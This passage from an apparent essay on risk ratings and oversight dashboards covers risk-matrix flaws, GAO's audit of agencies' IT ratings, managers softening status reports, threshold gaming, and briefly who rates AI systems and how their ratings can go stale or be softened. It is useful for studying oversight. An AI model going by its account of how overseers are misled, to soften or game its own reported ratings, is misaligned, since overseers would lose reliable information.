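Any matrix with both red and green therefore needs a third colour to keep them apart. Cox adds two more conditions. Betweenness means that a steady rise in probability and impact can't go from green to red without passing through another colour. Consistent colouring means, roughly, that cells covering equally high risks should all be red and cells covering equally low risks should all be green. Only one three-colour pattern for a 3×3 matrix meets all three conditions:

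| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

A 4×4 matrix also has just one valid pattern, with seven green cells, four red and five yellow.

Even the valid pattern puts some risks in the wrong order. If each scale is divided into equal thirds and the highest impact is a loss of £1 million, a 35% chance of losing £350,000 is yellow, with an expected loss of £122,500. But a 30% chance of losing £950,000 is green, with an expected loss of £285,000. Green also includes a 1% chance of losing £10,000, an expected loss of £100. Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

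Only a red risk and a green risk can be ranked with certainty. One of the grid's nine cells is red and five are green, so if risks are spread evenly over the grid, a random pair has one of each 12% of the time (2 × 1/9 × 5/9). Cox's illustrative figure for typical matrices is under 10%. These figures exclude every pair that could be in the wrong order, whether or not it is. The main problem is ties, since with the same even spread, about 43% of pairs have the same colour and only about 1% have different colours in the wrong order.

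This changes if the likelier risks are also the milder ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example of a 2×2 matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and the boundary between low and high is 0.5 on both axes, a hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65. It is rated medium, though its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.375 has frequency 0.375 and is rated low, though its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so the matrix ranks all such pairs wrongly and does worse than choosing at random.

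### Replies and later tests

The practical importance of this problem depends on how often real risks fall along a line like that one. Vatanpour and colleagues think they often do, because organisations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare. They tested a matrix on twelve infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood, using data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires.

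The colours nevertheless came out in the right order. Ten infections were green, with calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, and the two yellow infections had higher risks. The researchers found reversals only after inventing four more hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, lower than those of some real green infections. They concluded that people should not abandon matrices entirely but should use them to inform decisions rather than drive them. The test is reassuring about reversals, but it could hardly have found many because only two infections were outside green.

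The blood data also point to a problem with the formula itself. HIV and hepatitis G both had a calculated risk of 0.1, HIV because it was very severe and very rare, and hepatitis G because it was mild and fairly common. Few health ministers would treat the two as equal. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk rating needs to include how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid an outcome, as well as the outcome and its probability. He says that colours chosen by anyone other than the decision maker are meaningless.

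In Wall's example from the US Army, the matrix gives severity a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4, with no explanation. It colours a catastrophe that "almost never" happens yellow, whereas Cox's pattern would make it green. A department could reasonably choose yellow if it wants to give catastrophes more weight than their expected loss, but it ought to state that preference, since otherwise an overseer can't tell it from an arbitrary weight.

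Defenders also say that the critics attack a crude version of the tool. Glen Alleman, who worked with matrices on crewed spaceflight, commented under the Eight to Late post that probability and impact are ranges of possible values and that nobody should multiply them as single numbers. His programme defined each level in specific engineering terms, and a risk board then placed each risk in the grid. The post's author agreed, and replied that Cox's results apply where people do use a formula, which they often do because the full ranges are hard to work out.

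Others value matrices for their convenience. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of matrices, describes them as the favoured tool when there is little or no data. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists ease of use and quick ranking as strengths. It also lists as a limitation that risks cannot be aggregated, meaning that no number of low risks adds up to a medium one. This is a serious limitation for a dashboard, where somebody has to aggregate risks.

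Many organisations don't follow Cox's rules. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in an oil industry journal, reports that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Weather services, which use matrices to choose warning levels, may have a better method. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving each warning from the forecast probability of each level of severity, and a way to score the warnings afterwards. An AI overseer could use this method only if it had enough incidents to check the forecasts against.

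### A good average and a freeway ban

A combined rating cannot account for anything that nobody measured. Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities drove 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That crash rate would be green under almost any threshold.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". As Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there was no collision. The problem wasn't new. Earlier in the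 year the company had suspended freeway driving and recalled 4,000 cars after 13 incidents at closed freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

Using the worst colour as the overall rating would not have helped here. Waymo publishes results for five cities, and even in the weakest, Los Angeles, its cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the human crash rates in the comparison exclude freeways, and a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything hasn't crashed. The dashboard would have needed a separate indicator for entering closed roads, and a way of combining ratings that didn't hide a bad result on that indicator by averaging it with the others.

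The colour also depends on which crashes are counted. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Austin would therefore be red on the first measure and green on the second, though both can be right because they count different crashes over different periods.

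California's order covered only freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. A dashboard would have needed separate colours for freeways and city streets, rather than one for the whole fleet, to show that decision.

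## Who assigns the colour and how accurate it is

A combined colour is only as accurate as the colours that go into it, and people with a stake in a system often choose those colours. On the US government's IT Dashboard, CIOs rate their own agencies' projects, often starting from ratings that others propose. At the Department of Transportation, for example, the divisions that run the projects propose ratings, and the CIO's office reviews and revises them.

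GAO's 2016 audit covered 95 projects at 15 agencies. At least 80% of each project's 2015 budget was for development. GAO compared its own colour ratings for the projects with the CIOs' ratings for April 2015. The audit began that month, so the agencies had little chance to adjust their ratings in anticipation of it.

### From a risk register to a colour

A risk register is a project team's own list of what could go wrong, with a probability and an impact for each item. GAO took the registers from March 2015 and sorted every active risk into one of five levels of exposure, from very low to very high. It gave the levels weights of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27, so that many small risks would not mask a few serious ones. (One table in the audit gives the lowest weight as 4, but the worked example uses 0.) The auditors then averaged the weights for each project. A project was green if its average was below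 3, yellow if it was from 3 up to 9, and red if it was 9 or more.

In the worked example, a register has ten risks. Five are very low, one is low, two are moderate, one is high and one is very high. The weights add up to 0 + 1 + 6 + 9 + 27 = 43, so the average is 4.3 and the project is yellow.

After that, the auditors could make a colour worse but not better. They moved a project down one colour if more than half of its cost and schedule variances were red on the Dashboard, which changed eight colours. They changed one more based on briefings to review boards and earlier audit reports. These adjustments can explain at most nine of the cases in which GAO's colour was worse than the agency's.

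### What a green rating was worth

GAO saw more risk than the agency in 60 cases, the same in 22 and less in 13. An appendix gives both colours for every project, which makes it possible to build the full table:

| Agency's colour | GAO green | GAO yellow | GAO red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

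Agencies rated 61 projects green, but GAO rated only 10 of those green. If GAO's ratings were right, and the risk limit was the top of its green band, the other 51 (84%) were false greens.

The agencies' green ratings did not pick out the safer projects. GAO gave red to 38% of all the projects and to 38% of the ones that agencies had rated green. If every CIO had simply been one colour too generous, an overseer could have moved each rating down a step and still known which projects to look at first. But the CIOs' ratings matched GAO's on only 22 of the 95 projects, and shuffling the agencies' colours at random would produce about 24 matches on average. Knowing the agency's colour reduces the uncertainty about GAO's colour by about 0.05 bits out of 1.47, and chance alone would produce a reduction of about 0.03 bits in a table this small.

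Agencies rated 12 projects red, and GAO rated none of them green, so a red rating from an agency may have been slightly more informative. But if the ratings were shuffled at random among the projects, this would still happen about one time in nine.

The Department of Defense accounts for a lot of this. It rated 19 projects green, and GAO rated 14 of those red. The department's rating instructions describe its major projects as "inherently high risk" and rate each one relative to that baseline, so a Defense green meant low risk for a Defense project. That scale is defensible for use within the department, but it misleads anyone comparing colours across agencies. Outside Defense, GAO rated 9 of 42 green projects red, or 21%, compared with 26% of all projects there, so a green from those agencies was only slightly informative.

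### Why the colours differed

Agencies did not update 40 of the 95 ratings in April 2015, and GAO's colour matched only 5 of those, compared with 17 of the 55 they did update. Defense, which updated its ratings twice a year, accounted for 25 of the 40. If GAO had used Defense's next update, from June, the matches there would have risen from 4 to 10. At three agencies the rating process could take more than a month, so a new rating could be based on old data.

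The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviewed red projects every month, yellow ones every quarter and green ones every six months. This is a sensible way to divide reviewers' attention if the colours are right, but a project wrongly rated green waits longer for the review that would have caught the error.

Seven agencies did not rate active risks, meaning the specific things that could go wrong, such as a funding cut or the loss of key staff. Six of them rated whether the project followed the risk management process. Veterans Affairs (VA), for instance, checked whether a strategy existed, whether the risk register was complete and current, whether the team had ranked its risks and whether it had plans for them. A project could pass all four checks even if its register listed many serious, likely risks. GAO's colour matched 2 of the 14 ratings at these six agencies, and one of those matches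 was a coincidence. The Department of the Interior had rated a wildfire reporting system yellow because documents were missing, while GAO rated it yellow for its cost and schedule. The seventh agency, Health and Human Services, left risk out of its ratings, and GAO matched 1 of its 9.

Formulas did no better than judgement in GAO's comparison. Six agencies computed their ratings from scores, and the others relied on qualitative assessment. GAO's own assessments matched 3 of 26 ratings at the agencies with formulas and 19 of 69 at the rest, and GAO saw more risk than the agency did in a little over 60% of cases in both groups. Several of the formulas counted compliance with process, so they consistently measured something other than risk.

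These causes don't explain all of the disagreement between GAO and the agencies. GAO listed none of them at Transportation, the General Services Administration or the Social Security Administration, yet it rated 15 of their 27 projects as riskier than the agencies did. Many CIOs had looked at the same risks as GAO and judged them less serious. Social Security rated a benefits modernisation project green although half of its risks had high scores. Officials explained that every project faces these risks, which may be true, but common risks can still cause a project to fail.

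### GAO's colours were a judgement too

The table measures disagreement between the CIOs and GAO. It would measure the CIOs' error only if GAO's colours were correct, and nobody knows the true risk of these 95 projects. GAO did not follow the projects to see which failed. It conceded that risk ratings are inherently judgements and that CIOs could have had information the auditors never saw. It also said its method was meant to give a standard view across agencies, not to show them how to rate.

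Because the colour depends on the average score, adding trivial risks improves it. With five more trivial risks, the register in the worked example would average 2.9 and turn green. With only its four largest risks, it would average 10.5 and be red. A careful team that records every minor risk therefore gets a better colour than a team that records only serious ones.

The auditors also took the agencies' scores at face value. DHS officials said that project teams may inflate a risk's score to get management's attention, and gave this as a reason to doubt GAO's red rating for an emergency communications project that DHS had rated green. If such inflation is common, some of the 60 harsher ratings are based on scores that project teams raised to get help.

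In at least one case, the agency's reasoning looks better than GAO's. The Department of Commerce rated a weather data project yellow, and debated rating it red, because its managers had not been open about their work and had listed only generic risks. GAO rated it green because the scores in the risk register were low. A register that lists only generic risks is a bad sign, but GAO's calculation doesn't account for this.

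Three agencies disagreed with recommendations in the audit. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security objected to updating ratings every month. Only the Environmental Protection Agency rejected the finding that its ratings might understate risk. It had one project in the sample, which it had rated yellow and GAO had rated red.

OMB then dropped the monthly requirement, which more or less gave Defense and DHS what they had argued for. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, the agencies that had ignored active risks changed their procedures, though some took years. Agriculture had new criteria by November 2017, while State's framework came in December 2021. GAO closed these recommendations because the procedures had changed, which isn't evidence that the colours became more accurate.

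These reservations are unlikely to explain the whole result. The registers were the agencies' own, and if the scoring method had merely been too harsh, items the agencies rated green would still have scored as safer than those they rated red, but on GAO's scale they mostly did not.

### A kinder verdict in 2013

Three years earlier, GAO had found most ratings acceptable when it compared CIO ratings during 2012 for the ten most expensive projects at each of eight agencies with the agencies' supporting documents. The ratings were consistent with the documented risk for 53 of the 80 projects, partly consistent for 20 and inconsistent for 7. All seven were at VA, which could not submit ratings automatically for 19 months because it had decided to build the submission software instead of buying it.

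The two audits can't show that ratings got worse, because the auditors checked different things in each. In 2013 they checked whether each rating agreed with documents such as executive briefings and performance reviews, rather than assigning colours of their own. A rating could therefore pass the check even if the briefing it matched was too optimistic.

In 2013, all ten ratings at Transportation and all ten at Treasury were consistent with the documents. In 2016, GAO saw more risk than Transportation did in 11 of 15 projects and more than Treasury did in all three. One possible explanation is that the CIOs accurately reported what they were shown, but the bad news was lost somewhere between the risk register and the briefing. This is only a guess, because the projects and years differ.

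Some false greens were visible in the agencies' own papers. At the Department of Agriculture, the number of serious risks to a farm program system rose every month from May to July 2012. In September, a senior committee concluded that the project was off track and could not resolve its problems. The project's rating stayed green until November, when it changed to yellow, and it changed to red a month later.

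GAO also warned against reading too much into better colours. Agriculture and Commerce had raised some ratings partly because project teams were sending in fuller reports on time, which helps an overseer but doesn't make the project safer.

### Honest optimism and deliberate softening

A manager who rates a troubled project green may believe the rating. Treasury rated a payment system green although 20 of its 26 risks had high scores, because the team was well run and had always kept its risks from turning into problems. The officials may well have believed this, and they may have been right. People with optimism bias also believe their own ratings, so threatening to punish dishonesty would do little to correct the bias.

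Other managers know that the colour is too good. Snow and Keil's model in *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* separates the two problems. A manager can make an error in judging how the project stands, and can then slant the report to look better than the manager's own view. The size of the total distortion depended heavily on the slant. (They call the slant "bias", which is confusing here because optimism bias is sincere.)

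How often managers slant reports is uncertain. The best-known estimate comes from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007). *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) summarises it as finding that managers bias their reports on high-risk projects 60% of the time, and twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. That makes 40% of these reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. However, the figures come from a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and the answers of 56 project managers, not from a comparison of real reports with the actual state of the projects.

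Experiments have examined why people don't report bad news about projects. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) tested a model of this reluctance by varying two things, one of which was how much damage the project's failure would do. In this and later experiments, participants read about a hypothetical project in trouble and said whether they would report it. According to Keil and colleagues, the answers depended on factors including the organisation's climate, the harm from failure, who was at fault, how urgent the matter was and whether the participant could shift the blame. Such experiments can separate one cause from another, but they can't show how often people stay quiet in real offices, where someone who speaks up may miss out on a promotion.

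Surveys get closer to real projects but depend on people admitting what they did. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers for a 2009 paper on selective reporting. They found that optimistic slanting made reports worse and that better reporting went with better project performance. How selectively managers reported depended directly on the power of the executive receiving the reports, how well that executive communicated, and how far the manager trusted the executive. So the person who reads a colour partly determines how honestly managers report it. In a smaller survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, Anandasivam and Premm found slanted reports more likely in projects that were short of controls and in large or important projects, where an overseer most needs to trust the colours.

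The richest evidence comes from a field study of nine IT projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's funding. Keil and colleagues held 118 interviews with 95 people. The board rated eight of the projects green and one yellow when the researchers chose them, but the researchers found misreporting in eight of the nine.

Little of the misreporting was outright lying. Managers could defend many of the reports line by line, even though the overall impression was wrong. One supervisor knew that his team could not finish its training by the deadline. He put the training details in the monthly report, where a careful reader could have worked this out, but did not mark the problem as a risk. Another project reported contractors at the budgeted $60 an hour, whatever it was paying them. Some managers also relabelled costs or redefined what they had promised to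 deliver.

Auditing didn't stop the misreporting and may have made it worse. Project managers who found the board unfair or useless told it as little as they could. The auditors took that for incompetence or deceit and asked for more, which confirmed the managers' opinion of them. In one meeting, an auditor asked a project manager whether he had a schedule for which counties would get the new system next. He had a plan but no exact dates, so he said no, and the state's chief technology officer soon called the agency. On the one project without misreporting, staff had met with the auditors and agreed on what the auditors expected.

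All nine projects were under audit, so the study can't show whether they would have reported more honestly without it. The survey of government professionals suggests that controls help. Both could be right if the effect of controls depends on whether managers think they are fair and useful, but nobody has tested that directly.

### What three layers do to a red

A colour often passes through several people before it reaches a board. Suppose a project manager, a division head and a director each pass it on, and each improves it by one step with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A red rating reaches the board unchanged only if all three leave it alone, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34%. There is a 44% chance that exactly one of them softens it and the board sees amber, and a 22% chance that at least two do and the board sees green, even though nobody changed it by more than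 one step.

The result depends a lot on the probability:

| Chance that each layer softens | Red arrives as red | Red arrives as amber | Red arrives as green | Amber arrives as green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 24% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 44% | 22% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 38% | 50% | 88% |

The 0.3 is only illustrative. Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated that 40% of reports were too optimistic, but that is a different quantity, since a manager can slant a report without changing its colour. The layers also may not be independent. A division head who knows that project managers soften their ratings may move a colour back towards red, and one who sees a clear green may find it easier to approve without questioning it.

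An overseer can't detect softening from the mix of colours. Suppose a body has 24 green, 12 amber and 4 red systems, and ratings pass through three layers of reporting, each with a 0.3 chance of softening a rating by one step. Its board would see about 33 green, 6 amber and 1 red. That is close to the mix that the eight American agencies reported in August 2013, scaled to forty systems, but an organisation with honest managers and few problems would report the same mix.

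Pessimistic managers don't cancel out the optimists. If each layer also makes a colour one step worse with probability 0.15, keeping the two-to-one ratio, a red still reaches the board as green 19% of the time, almost as often as it would without the pessimists. In addition, 28% of true greens reach the board as amber or red.

### Why a finer scale may not help

Asking managers for a score out of 100 can fail to recover the detail that three colours lose. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in their 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, one person knows something, has a known bias and can say anything without penalty. A second person must act on what the first one says.

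In a simple example, risk runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to give each system as much scrutiny as its risk, but the manager always wants 5 points less. For a system with a risk of 60, the manager reports 55 if the overseer believes exact scores. The overseer knows this and adds 5, so the manager reports 50, and the exact scores are no longer informative.

Broad categories can keep reports honest because a manager can only misreport by a large amount. If managers want 5 points less scrutiny than their system's risk warrants, three categories work: green from 0 to 53.3, amber from 53.3 to 86.7, and red above that. The overseer knows only the category, so it applies the average scrutiny for that category, which is about 27 for green, 70 for amber and 93 for red. A manager whose system has a risk of 60 would like scrutiny of 55. Amber brings 15 points more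 than that and green brings 28 fewer, so the manager honestly reports amber.

In this example, n categories can be credible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias as a share of the scale:

| Manager wants scrutiny lower by | Most categories that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 (the report carries no information) |

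A manager with a 5-point bias will give an overseer at most three levels of information, even on a ten-level scale. The extra levels help only if the overseer first reduces the bias, for instance by making it less painful to report an amber.

Green also covers more than half of the scale, so a mostly green dashboard needn't mean that anyone is lying. The overseer in the model knows this and responds to green with moderate scrutiny. A real board would misread an honest report if it took green to mean "close to zero".

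The model simplifies a lot. It assumes that the overseer knows the size of the manager's bias but can't check anything, and that the manager faces no penalty for a false report. It also assumes that the manager wants more scrutiny for a riskier system, but slightly less than the overseer does. A manager who always wants as little scrutiny as possible can't credibly convey anything, however many levels the scale has. If the overseer can inspect the evidence, the limit on categories no longer holds and a finer scale may be well worth having. The argument against fine scales therefore applies to judged ratings that nobody verifies. It is much weaker for a rate computed from a random sample of transcripts, as long as the manager doesn't choose the sample.

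### Who rates AI systems

The people responsible for an AI system usually rate it themselves. At the imaginary benefits body, the manager in charge of the assistant sets its rating. Developers of the most advanced models generally assess their own models' dangers, sometimes with outside testers. UK service assessments are an exception, because panels run them.

There is little evidence on how accurate these ratings are. As of December 2026, there seems to be no AI counterpart to GAO's 2016 audit, in which an outsider rated dozens of systems from the owners' own records and published its ratings beside the owners'. Public comparisons of a developer's assessment with an independent one of the same model are too few to show how often a green rating is wrong. It is therefore unknown whether an AI developer's green rating is more or less reliable than a federal CIO's.

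Part of the difficulty is getting access to the underlying records. GAO could compare colours because the agencies had to hand over their risk registers. The closest equivalent for an AI system would be the developer's full record of failed tests, incidents and known weaknesses. An outside assessor who sees only a summary can't tell whether someone has softened it.

The causes GAO found could easily carry over to AI. A department can rate the benefits assistant green because its impact assessment is complete and its risk log is up to date, even though the assistant gives 320 unsupported answers a month. That would repeat the mistake of the six agencies that rated compliance. Stale ratings may do more harm with AI than with ordinary IT projects, because a supplier can replace the model behind the assistant overnight, and last month's colour then describes a different system.

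Buying the assistant from a supplier also adds a layer of reporting. If the supplier's account manager softens bad news as often as the three people inside the body do, a red rating reaches the board as red 24% of the time and as green 35%. The body's own audit of 500 answers would bypass the supplier, but only for faults that appear in those answers.

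## What people do to land on the right side of a threshold

A computed rating is harder to soften than one based on judgment, but people can still change the number behind it, and when the threshold is published they know exactly how much it has to change.

### Why a line changes behaviour

A threshold concentrates the whole reward for improvement on the few projects near it. On the US IT Dashboard, for example, a project with a cost overrun below 10% was green. Suppose a green rating saves a manager $25,000 worth of extra reviews, and removing one point of overrun takes $10,000 of real work. A manager at 12% will do the work, because it costs about $20,000. A manager at 13% won't, because it costs about $30,000, and a manager at 8% is already green and has no reason to act. If the Dashboard showed only percentages, and each point were worth $1,000 to the manager, none of the three would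 act.

Now suppose the manager can also make the overrun look smaller, at $2,000 per point, by delaying an invoice or revising the plan. The manager at 12% will do that instead of the real work, and so will managers with overruns of up to about 22%. Whether a threshold leads people to improve the system therefore depends largely on whether that is cheaper than changing its score.

People who already meet a threshold have little reason to improve. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied targets in the English health service, call this a threshold effect. Collins and Curtis (2018) summarise it in *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, writing that a minimum standard encourages those below it to improve and lets those above it stagnate.

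Crossing a threshold can be worth money, as house prices show. In the UK, homes with an energy score from 55 to 68 are in band D, and those from 69 to 80 are in band C. The step from 68 to 69 is no bigger than the step from 67 to 68, but LSE researchers analysed more than 7 million sales and found that prices jumped on average when a single point took a home into a higher band.

### How to detect bunching

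Bunching is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. To measure it, economists estimate how many cases there would be at each value if the threshold didn't exist. They usually fit a smooth curve to the data, leaving out the area around the threshold, and then use the curve to fill the gap. Here is an imaginary set of projects with a green limit of 10%:

| Cost overrun | Projects counted | Projects expected | Difference |
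|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| 8% to 9% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 9% to 10% | 60 | 37 | +23 |
| 10% to 11% | 11 | 34 | −23 |
| 11% to 12% | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| 12% to 13% | 28 | 28 | 0 |

A straight line through the four outer rows gives 37 and 34 managers for the two middle rows. The most likely explanation for the difference from the actual counts is that 23 of the 34 managers who would have been just over the threshold found a way to get under it.

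The count doesn't show which of the 60 projects are the extra 23, since 37 would have been there anyway. It also doesn't show whether the managers cut their costs or adjusted their figures. And it needs a lot of cases, because an organisation with forty AI systems would have too few near any one threshold to tell bunching from chance.

Values can also cluster on the right side of a threshold for reasons unrelated to it. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) found that many milk products in Chile already had just under 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres before a law on warning labels made that its strictest limit for liquids. Whole milk naturally contains about that much sugar. Someone who looked only at data from after the law could have mistaken this cluster for a response to it, so the best studies compare the same products with and without the threshold.

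### Less sugar but the same sweetness

Since June 2016, Chilean law has required packaged food to carry a black warning label for each limit it exceeds on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. For solid food, the first limits on sugar and calories were 22.5 grams and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) compared 94 breakfast cereals before and after the law, using sales records from Walmart, the country's largest food retailer, and the cereals' nutrition tables. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, which gave manufacturers good reason to avoid a label.

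In 2016, 55 of the cereals were above the calorie limit. By 2018, 13 of those had moved below it, and 8 of the 13 had stopped right at the limit. For sugar, 9 of 27 moved below, 6 of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. That is bunching, but the recipes did change. Weighted by earlier sales, average sugar content fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%. (The figures come from the packets, so they rely on the manufacturers' honesty, though a laboratory could check them.)

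Alé-Chilet and Moshary (2022), in *Beyond Consumer Switching*, found bunching in the same market with different data. The share of cereals under the calorie limit rose from about 13% to 28%, according to Chicago Booth's *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*. The calorie content of the cereal people bought fell by 4%, and roughly half of that drop came from new recipes for cereals they already bought. The researchers found no bunching before the law, and none at the 2016 limits after the government tightened them in 2018, as Ingredients Network reports. The limits are therefore the most likely cause of the bunching.

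Manufacturers changed their products more when it was cheaper to do so. They reformulated nearly all the yogurts that had been over the sugar limit, but only about 5% of the cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace the sugar in yogurt, whereas a cookie needs sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. The 2025 study found little sign that manufacturers had made the levels of other nutrients less healthy to compensate.

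Whether this counts as real improvement depends on the aim. Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues (2022), in *Did the sweetness of beverages change with the Chilean Food Labeling*, followed the drinks that more than 2,000 Chilean households bought. In the first phase of Chile's food labelling law, sweetness from sugar was 14.5% lower compared with earlier trends and sweetness from other sweeteners was 35.4% higher, so total sweetness hardly changed. The law succeeded if the aim was less sugar, but not if it was also meant to stop children getting used to very sweet drinks.

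The Chilean results are also relevant to where a threshold should be. In Barahona and colleagues' economic model, the best limit overall is stricter than the best limit for informing shoppers, because a stricter limit gives manufacturers more reason to change their recipes. The stricter limit would cut sugar intake by a further 38%. An organisation that sets thresholds only to make its dashboard informative may therefore set them too loosely.

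### A score that the assessor types in

Irish home energy ratings depend more on the assessor, who enters over 130 characteristics of the home into a program that updates the grade on screen after every entry. There are 15 grades, from A1 to G, and each step up is associated with a sale price about 1% higher.

Collins and Curtis studied homes whose owners had received a grant for energy improvements. Each home had one rating for its condition before the work and one for after. The "after" ratings bunched on the good side of most thresholds, especially where the letter grade changed. The excess was about 4.5% of ratings, or 5,106 homes. The "before" ratings had no such excess. Assessors calculated both ratings with the same software, so the software probably didn't cause the bunching.

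Homes just inside a threshold had more low-energy lighting than other homes. An owner who was just short of a better grade may have bought new bulbs, or the assessor may have entered a higher percentage. Collins and Curtis thought the first more likely. No assessor with 300 or more ratings stood out, and bunching was not clearly related to how concentrated the local market for assessors was. In their 2017 slides, however, Collins and Curtis concluded more bluntly that low-energy lighting "is manipulated and is difficult to audit". Settling the question would require going back to the homes to count the bulbs.

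Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, studied 77,444 homes sold in Ireland and found that bunching was stronger among existing homes than among new ones, which builders could have designed to meet a threshold. They concluded that assessors were probably being lenient to get repeat business. Both explanations could be right, because the owners in the other study had just paid for improvements and may have been more willing to do a little extra.

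The evidence of cheating is stronger for vehicle emissions tests. Hyland and colleagues describe a study by Pierce and Snyder of tests after the limits became stricter. Of the vehicles that would have passed under the old limits but should have failed under the new ones, half had their scores shifted into the passing range. Pierce and Snyder attributed this to illegal behaviour by inspectors, not to repairs made before the test. Hubbard found that drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them before. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor gives the auditor much the same reason to be lenient.

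### Restaurant grades and food poisoning

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspection, with an A for at least 90 points out of 100. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. This became one of the best-known findings in favour of public grades.

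The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway. Using the same method, they found the same "effect" in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

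Inspectors can also help a restaurant get a better grade by overlooking a minor violation. In New York, where 13 violation points earn an A and 14 a B, Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found far more inspections with scores that just earned an A than with scores that just missed one. There is good evidence that grades affect scores, but very little that they prevent illness. Kitchens may still be cleaner without hospital admissions showing it, because most food poisoning never puts anyone in hospital, which makes admissions a crude measure of hygiene.

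### The four-hour target

England's target for emergency departments is a better test of whether gaming cancels the benefit of a threshold, because researchers have studied both the gaming and the benefit. From the early 2000s, the government required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) write that the reported share of patients spending more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Some hospitals achieved this by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring. Others left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Ambulance services had their own target, to reach the most urgent cases within eight minutes, and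 inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to meet it. Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the reported improvement was real, and they criticised the government for making so little effort to find out.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) studied the four-hour target using the spike in patients' departures just before the four-hour mark. It estimated what the pattern would have been without the target and compared outcomes. The affected patients waited about 20 minutes less, and about 14% fewer of them died. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, probably in some cases mainly to meet the target. The evidence suggested that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

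The mortality result is more convincing than any figure for waits, because a hospital can keep patients in ambulances so that their wait isn't counted, but it can't easily hide a death. The result still has weaknesses. The target applied across England, so there were no comparable hospitals without it, and the estimate depends on the curve used in their place. The researchers also had to adjust for doctors choosing which patients to hurry.

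On this evidence, gaming was widespread, but the target still did a lot of good. One reason may be that shortening a wait, unlike "correcting" a recorded ambulance time, helps patients even if the hospital does it only to improve its figures.

### New baselines and missing projects

Managers can also get a better colour by changing what they compare a project with. The IT Dashboard measured projects against the agencies' own plans, so an agency could reset a project's measured deviation to zero by submitting a new plan.

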